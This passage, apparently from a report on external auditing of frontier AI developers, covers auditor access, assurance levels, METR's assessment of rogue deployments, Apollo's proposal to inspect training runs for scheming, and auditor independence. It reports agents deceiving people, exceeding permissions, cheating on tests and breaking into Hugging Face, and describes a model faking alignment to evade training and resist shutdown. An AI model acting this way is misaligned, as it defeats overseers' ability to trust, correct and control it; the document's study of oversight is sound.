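| API only | Send prompts and read the answers | How does the product respond to the requests the auditor thought of? |
| Model without safeguards | Test a version that has no training to refuse, or switch off its filters | What could the model do for someone who got round the safeguards? |
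| Visible reasoning | Read the model's unedited chain of thought | Did the model fail at the task, refuse it or hold back? |
| Weights and internals | Inspect the calculations inside the model and retrain it | Does the model have abilities that prompts alone do not bring out? |
| Training data | Examine the material and the rewards that shaped the model | What could the model have learned, and did training reward bad behaviour? |
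| Logs | Check records of use, filter decisions and computing power | Did the safeguard run in practice, and do any undisclosed systems exist? |
| Staff | Interview the people who build, test and release models | Do people follow the written procedures, and who can stop a release? |

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had little more than API access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. They call it black-box access because the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information. With white-box access, the auditor can see the whole model, including its weights, and can retrain it. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to the developer's data, code, documents and test results.

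One of the main arguments for letting auditors see more than a model's answers is that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. Suppose the model gives a particular dangerous answer to a request once in 50,000 tries. An auditor who makes the request 1,000 times has about a 2% chance of seeing that answer, but customers who make it a million times would get the answer about 20 times. With a form of grey-box access that shows the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the auditor can estimate the chance of that answer without waiting for it to appear.

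A model that has learned to refuse a request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and a short round of retraining can bring that knowledge out.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, the method works on any kind of model, and the developer runs fewer risks than with deeper access. Both papers can be right, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. In the example, the auditor could test much of the claim about the filter through the customer API. The claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder to support this way, since a model can fail to show an ability for many reasons.

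One reason to give auditors deeper access is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release, and that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access.

An audit report should list the techniques the auditor could use, because researchers define labels such as "grey-box" differently. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count retraining the model on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box.

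Developers have good reasons to hesitate before granting deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, or use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Developers can reduce these risks by letting auditors run analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. They can also provide on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts, and log what each auditor opens.

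Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep some test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Some software can protect both the model and the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had tried such software only on small models that were not in commercial use.

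The auditor also needs enough time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. In a week, evaluators can look for obvious weaknesses with tools they already have, but they can rarely build a new test or repeat one that went wrong. But during a longer audit, the developer may keep changing the model while the auditor tests an older copy.

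### Testing the model and checking the records

The auditor can repeat the developer's tests or design new ones. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who repeat tests usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating a test can reveal mistakes in the original work or show that a result depended on the exact wording of a prompt. But a repeated test has the same blind spots as the original, so auditors also need the freedom to choose their own methods.

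Much of the work in testing a dangerous ability is elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50% on a set of laboratory-planning tasks and reports that its model scored 40%. The auditor repeats the test under the same conditions and gets the same score. The auditor then switches to a version of the model that does not refuse, adds a search tool and allows several attempts at each task, and the score rises to 58%. The developer reported its result accurately, but the model is above the threshold if the threshold refers to what a determined user could achieve.

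Good test results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about what happens outside its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less certain as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents working together. Auditors can reduce the problem by testing under realistic conditions and confirming that customers get the same model the auditors tested.

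The auditor needs a different kind of evidence for the claim about the filter. A few test prompts can show that the filter works today on the auditor's account. To find out whether it screened every conversation last month, the auditor can compare the conversation log with the filter's log and look for products missing from either. Release checklists and decision records help show whether staff followed the company's procedures. Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, such as a two-day filter failure that an engineer remembers.

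Auditors can find it difficult to publish what staff tell them in interviews. Mowshowitz reports that, under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It therefore helps auditors to have several sources for the same point. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts of what the model did, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

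If a company refuses to hand over records and has no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor count the gap against the company, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company could get a better assessment by withholding a bad result than by disclosing it.

### Correcting errors and reporting

Before finishing the report, the auditor shows the developer a draft so that it can correct errors of fact. In the example, the developer might prove that the auditor had tested last month's filter by mistake, and the auditor would have to repeat the test. The developer might also object that 58% is an unfair figure because few users would go to so much trouble. This is a matter of judgement, so the auditor should consider the objection but need not change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting the company's responses and, where appropriate, including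 them in the final record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

The developer may also fix a problem before publication. This is one benefit of an audit, but the auditor has to test the new version before reporting that the fix worked.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the report should state what the auditor did and did not examine, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommended remedies. The company's board and relevant executives receive the full report, while the public may get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. In the example, the auditor might conclude that the filter ran on every listed product during the month under review, and that the model is above the biological threshold. The auditor might add that the company supplied the list of products and that nobody had checked whether it was complete.

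### Four levels of assurance

How much a reservation like this matters depends on how far the reader trusts the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much an audit's conclusion depends on that trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with its reasoning and with filters on or off; some internal information | Most of what the company says |
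| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of the main systems, samples of logs and training data, safety documents, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, major decisions as the company makes them, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
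| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks |

At the lower two levels, auditors can find mistakes and careless work but could easily miss deliberate deception. In the example, an AAL-1 auditor would accept the developer's list of products, and an AAL-2 auditor would check samples of it against other records. An AAL-3 auditor would look for products and models the developer had left off the list, and AAL-4 is meant to catch a developer working hard to hide them.

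Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year.

In January 2026, AAL-3 and AAL-4 were judged not yet feasible, for three reasons. The hardest problem is showing that the company has left out nothing important. For example, an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or the company could train a model that it never mentions. Auditors hope to limit hidden training through compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power. If reliable records explained 97% of a company's computing time, a hidden training run could have used no more than the remaining 3%. But this accounting is difficult, and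 at the lower levels auditors will probably have to accept the company's figures.

The second reason is that the evidence a sceptical outsider most wants to see is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs could partly solve this problem by letting a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but the calculations are still too slow for practical use at scale. The third reason is that someone can switch off a safeguard almost instantly, so a high level of assurance requires constant monitoring. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could do some of this monitoring, but AAL-3 also requires the authority to examine any system, process or decision.

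Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but said both dates were uncertain.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, shows how these steps worked in practice. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one kind of harm, a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and was not tied to a product release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the company was progressing.

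METR described the harm in terms of means (what the agents are able to do), motive (whether they might attempt something harmful) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also asked how the companies used agents in their work. According to METR, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

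To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cases in which agents had cheated in its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which is reasonable because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. However, real incidents are an incomplete sample, because somebody has to notice and report them.

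To assess opportunity, METR examined how the companies monitored their agents and whether a model could do difficult work without writing out its reasoning. It found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, which would include surviving a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

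METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could remove or anonymise any of their non-public information before it appeared in the public report. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication and made small edits for accuracy or to add information, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

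The assessment fits best at the upper end of AAL-1. It resembles AAL-2 in that METR looked at whole companies, saw a wide range of internal information and considered safeguards as well as models. However, AAL-2 conclusions should come mainly from evidence the auditor has gathered directly. METR tested the models itself to assess means, but for opportunity it relied more heavily on the companies' descriptions of their monitoring and on their statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

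In a separate project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring, the kind of direct work that AAL-2 requires. This might justify a higher level for some findings about Anthropic. METR hopes to do similar work with other companies, but confidence in a joint conclusion about four companies should be limited by the evidence on the company METR examined least.

### Testing the final model or the whole training run

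METR says periodic assessments of a company seem much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its public release. Staff may use a model for months before its release, so a test at release comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done inside the company.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) extends this argument to the training itself. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Investigators can catch a scheming model if it makes visible mistakes, or if they understand its reasoning well enough to predict how it would act in other situations. But a careful final model whose reasoning they cannot interpret would pass every test.

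Such a model might have been easier to catch earlier in training. Suppose that a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, writes in its reasoning that it should behave well for now so that training does not change its goals. The developer notices and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning. After several rounds of this, the disturbing passages are gone. The model may have lost those goals, or it may have learned to stop writing about them, and auditors who test only the final model might not be able to tell which.

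Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment to deal with this. In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test copies of the model from different stages of training. In data inspections, they examine the training examples, tasks and rewards, which can reveal whether training rewarded scheming. In process reviews, the developer records each problem it noticed during training and how it responded, so that outsiders can judge whether repeated fixes have removed only the visible signs of the problems.

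This argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a model of this kind emerge outside experiments, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access. Scheming could also be undetectable at every stage, in which case neither approach would work. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

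The work also requires access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Outsiders can work while training continues, so they need not delay a release. OpenAI agreed to a pilot four months after Apollo published the proposal. In the first stage, Apollo is to receive training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of OpenAI's interventions, which together cover part of each of the three kinds of assessment.

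Auditors will still need to test the final model, because customers use that version, thieves would most want to steal it, and its abilities may differ from those of any earlier checkpoint.

### How long a finding stays valid

METR's conclusion was two months old when it was published. By July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was four months old and did not cover any model the companies had built since. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

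Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings. If one of these changed in an important way, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. They suggest checking governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring for anything that can change daily. In the example, the finding about the filter might lapse as soon as the developer adjusted it, while a finding about who can stop a release might hold for a year.

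Developers make small updates all the time, and the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. AISI suggests testing again when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, or when the developer makes a significant change to the system. Its examples of significant changes include adding web search, letting the model take in longer texts, and allowing customers to retrain it.

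AISI also lists other people's advances, because a new technique can bring out abilities in an unchanged model. An alarming result therefore usually stays valid longer than a reassuring one, which may hold only until someone finds a better method.

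## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is independent if its conclusions depend only on the evidence, and not on how they would affect the auditor or the company being audited. Nobody can observe this directly, so outsiders look at the auditor's circumstances, such as who pays it and who can edit its reports. An auditor can be independent of the company in some respects but not others.

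### Six parts of independence

The most familiar part of independence is financial. Suppose a state agency assigns a firm to audit a developer, with full access and the right to publish. If the firm's consulting arm earns $50 million a year from that developer, its partners still have a reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to be economically and operationally independent of the company, according to Infobae. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives two examples, holding no shares and receiving no funding. Accenture does not clearly meet that condition, because it has a joint business group with Anthropic.

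An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on that company to choose it. METR turns away even donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction, yet it can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies invited it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators talk to her about being careful so that the companies will invite them back.

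Independence also depends on access, because a company can steer even an honest auditor's conclusion by controlling what the auditor sees. METR's *Featured Research* lists several 2025 evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, each marked "no company involvement". Neither developer could choose the evaluator or edit the findings. But without their cooperation, METR could not interview staff or read internal records, so it had little way to check how the companies trained or guarded their models.

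METR and Redwood Research did not fully control what was published about a pilot they ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Reuters reports that the evaluators described their access to OpenAI's internal infrastructure as deep, and METR takes no payment for such work. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and they could not independently disclose any redactions.

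People also move between auditors and the developers they audit. An evaluator who led an audit while negotiating for a job at the auditee would have a personal reason to be lenient, even if their organisation took no money from the developer and could publish freely. Developers also worry about people moving from their offices to a rival's.

Finally, an auditor may have to review its own earlier work. METR has advised developers on their frontier safety policies, the voluntary frameworks that auditors now test companies against. An organisation that helped write a capability threshold could check fairly whether the developer had kept to it, but would find it harder to say that the threshold was too weak. Goodfire is helping OpenAI debug models during training, so if it later audited those models, it would be judging repairs it had helped to make.

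### Why an auditor might be lenient

The usual argument against letting a company choose and pay its auditor has four premises:

1. The auditor wants more work from the company.
2. The company prefers a favourable report and can tell which auditors are likely to write one.
3. The company can move to a more lenient auditor or, where audits are voluntary, stop having them.
4. Readers cannot easily tell a lenient audit from a strict one, so leniency costs the auditor little.

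If all four conditions hold, lenient auditors will take business from strict ones, even if nobody takes a bribe or lies. Auditors who happen to interpret doubtful evidence generously will grow, and the others will notice that leniency attracts clients.

The first premise is weaker for a non-profit that takes no fees, although it still needs access to do its research. The second can be challenged because a developer may badly want to know about its own flaws. John Strand, who owns a security company, makes this point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, describing models going rogue as a business risk. But a developer can want to hear bad news and still want to keep it private, and a confidential report would satisfy both wishes.

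Customers could correct the problem by insisting on strict auditors, but Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, doubts that they will. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl points out that people who buy a building want strong fire codes because they could lose the building. Some buyers of AI, however, might prefer a lightly audited product, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

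The shortage of auditors counts both for and against the third premise. A company that dislikes its auditor has few others to choose from, but if the audit is voluntary, the company can drop it altogether.

Financial auditing offers evidence for and against the fourth premise. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, lost its customers after Enron collapsed. Yet Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. In both cases, outsiders learned that the audits were poor only after the client collapsed.

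### The trial in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence for the argument comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested it in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their emissions. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

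The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers picked about half the plants at random, assigned each of these a random auditor, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then made back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

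Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty or skill of particular firms.

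The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show the separate effects of random assignment, back-checks and pooled payment. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual price of an audit, and some auditors may have done better work because they could afford to.

The back-checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and get a number most people will accept. No such instrument exists for a model's willingness to deceive, and a second evaluator would need equal access to the same version of the model. The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas the developer in a voluntary audit may face only embarrassment. But the Gujarat auditors misreported something a probe can measure, and an auditor judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate has far more room to be generous without anyone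 being able to prove it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. According to Scholl, if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank could take the bundle to a more compliant agency.

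Government recognition did not remove the rating agencies' incentive to be lenient. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. When large numbers of borrowers defaulted, many supposedly safe securities lost much of their value. Leniency was one cause, but the agencies' models also underestimated how many mortgages would fail together if house prices fell nationwide.

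Scholl uses this history to argue against proposals for a government to license private AI auditors and let developers choose among them, as California's SB 813 will allow. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, made the same comparison when speaking to Jefferson Public Radio.

The comparison with rating agencies fits commercial auditors better than the whole field. Rating agencies depended on fees from the banks, while METR takes no fees from developers and has published unfavourable verdicts about them. The agencies also sold thousands of similar ratings on a common scale, so a bank could easily see which agency was most generous. AI auditors have produced few reports, using different methods to answer different questions, so it is harder for now for developers to shop for a favourable verdict. It would become easier if governments licensed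 a dozen firms to certify the same thing.

In other respects, AI auditors have a harder job than credit rating agencies. An agency could in principle read the record of every loan in a bundle, but no auditor can determine everything a model has learned. Investors could also eventually compare ratings with defaults, but an auditor who wrongly finds that a model poses little catastrophic risk may look right for years because catastrophes are rare.

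### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026

Most of the embedded evaluators' terms date from October and November 2026. The table compares them with the summer pilot, using Reuters, Infobae, Mowshowitz, Mother Jones and NPR as sources.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access, including to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | Code, documents and some technical staff; one researcher from each organisation, with an escort | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose this |
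| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow questions; at present, the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | Broader than the first tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with access close to an employee's; staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly challenge |
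| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, data and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI with METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring under discussion | Copies of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
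| OpenAI with Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than at OpenAI. At Anthropic, the main things it cannot see are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. At OpenAI, it will examine one training run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, though it can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that this was less than METR had proposed in October.

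Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can veto METR's conclusions, but redactions can weaken a conclusion by removing the evidence for it. Anthropic can redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions.

A right to challenge redactions does not cover everything a company keeps from readers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on evidence that was never public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

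The terms for publishing evaluators' findings were in dispute until shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Dario Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

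Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operated. This is a reasonable precaution against accidental leaks, but it also means that a new evaluator has to satisfy Anthropic before being free to criticise the company without permission.

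OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that under its standard practice evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot did not follow that practice. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

A related problem arose that summer in a separate investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main findings had survived, which is reassuring, but emphasis also affects what readers take from a report, and an independent author would normally control it.

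### The critics and the companies' replies

When OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, critics compared them with Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

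Apollo's terms give OpenAI some control over interviews. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter someone with a complaint about management from calling. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

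OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for key safety claims. Both sides could be right, because access can be deep enough to test the claims OpenAI selected but too narrow to reveal a problem nobody had thought to include.

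Anthropic compares METR's staff with resident examiners, the officials whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners whose methods draw on decades of experience. He thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Resident examiners also have legal authority, and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

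Dismissals at OpenAI added to doubts about whether staff can speak freely to auditors. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

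OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more detail. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose account is right.

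The three also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR among the assessors it announced in November. The dismissals could still affect an audit, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because employees who do not know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. A written rule on what staff may discuss with auditors, with protection for anyone who follows it, would help both the company and the evaluators.

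### Proposed remedies

The researchers and evaluators who signed the September 2026 letter in favour of standards urged developers to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They suggested that each developer give several groups the same access as its own safety staff. RBC-Ukraine reports that the signatories also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliation by the companies.

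Having several evaluators makes leniency riskier, because another group may find what the first one overlooked. But it also costs more and gives more people access to secrets, and there may not be enough qualified groups.

Under **pooled funding**, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. But if each developer picked its own evaluator, the evaluator would still have a reason to please it. The largest contributors could also threaten to leave the fund, unless the law made them pay.

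**Assignment by the state** would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, as random assignment did in Gujarat. Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make private auditors improve their methods. An agency could partly restore that competition by assigning more work to auditors whose findings held up when others repeated them. A purely random draw might send experts on biological weapons to audit a company's defences against hacking. Drawing only from auditors qualified for each task would avoid this, but in some specialities only one or two organisations might qualify. Assignment would also make auditors depend on the government instead of the company, and the government may have its own reasons to favour a national champion.

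**Disclosure** is easier than either of these. An auditor can publish who paid it, who chose it, what access it had and which of its staff used to work for the auditee. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. The objection is that disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* about the UN panel, which had named its donors but not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their funding: "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". The same applies to non-profit evaluators, which may avoid developers' money but still depend on a few philanthropists.

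**Cooling-off periods** would stop people from moving straight between an auditor and a company it audits. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. A similar rule for AI would exclude some of the people best qualified for the work, because few people outside the developers know how the largest models are trained. Reuters reports that developers have discussed a different restriction with evaluators, which would stop someone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator that could work for only one developer would become more dependent on it.

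**A body that audits the auditors** could repeat some of their work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and punish those who had been careless or lenient. After Enron, the United States set up such a body for accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. An equivalent for AI would need its own access to secret material and its own specialists, whom it would have to compete with the auditors to hire. It might also hesitate to close down a bad auditor if there were few others. Scholl says governments have already avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few would remain.

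Any of these remedies could be required by law, and Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent audits that companies stage mainly to reassure the public. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

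California's AB 1405 requires an audit report to disclose important gaps in the auditor's access, which makes it harder for the auditor to hide restrictions the company imposed. But the law guarantees the report only to the company, which already knows what it withheld, so customers and investors may never learn of the gaps.

Illinois's SB 315 borrows its auditing standards from financial accounting, where they require the auditor to be independent of the client. Accountants' independence rules deal mainly with financial interests, family and employment ties, and other services the auditor sells to the client. They do much less to address an evaluator's dependence on free use of the client's models or on being invited back, and they allow a company to choose and pay its own auditor.

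## Turning model behaviour into numbers

Many criteria for frontier models refer to a level of ability, and auditors usually estimate that level by running tests and counting successes. The meaning of the count depends on the test's design and the number of runs, so even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest can publish a misleading figure.

### From a worry to a figure

Suppose an auditor worries that a model could break into a company's network without human help. The auditor first defines the property to measure, such as the model's ability to get from an ordinary employee's account to the main server unaided. The auditor then sets a task that tests this ability, such as finding a secret file on the main server of a simulated network. A scoring rule defines what counts as success, such as retrieving the file within 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads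 and writes). Because a model can act differently each time, the auditor runs the task repeatedly, estimates the success rate, works out how far chance could have shifted the estimate, and compares the result with a threshold.

A different choice at any of these steps can change the figure. A model that always completes nine of the attack's ten stages but never reaches the file scores 0% under this rule, and would score 90% if each stage earned credit. The first score shows whether the model could do the job alone, while the second is closer to a measure of how much work it could save a human hacker.

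A test has construct validity if it measures what its users claim it measures. If nobody watches the simulated network for intruders, the test measures the ability to attack an undefended network. The score might fairly indicate the danger to a small firm with no security staff, but it would exaggerate the danger to a bank. Besides checking that the task includes the bottleneck, auditors can check whether models with higher scores do better at similar work outside the test.

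### How much a few runs can show

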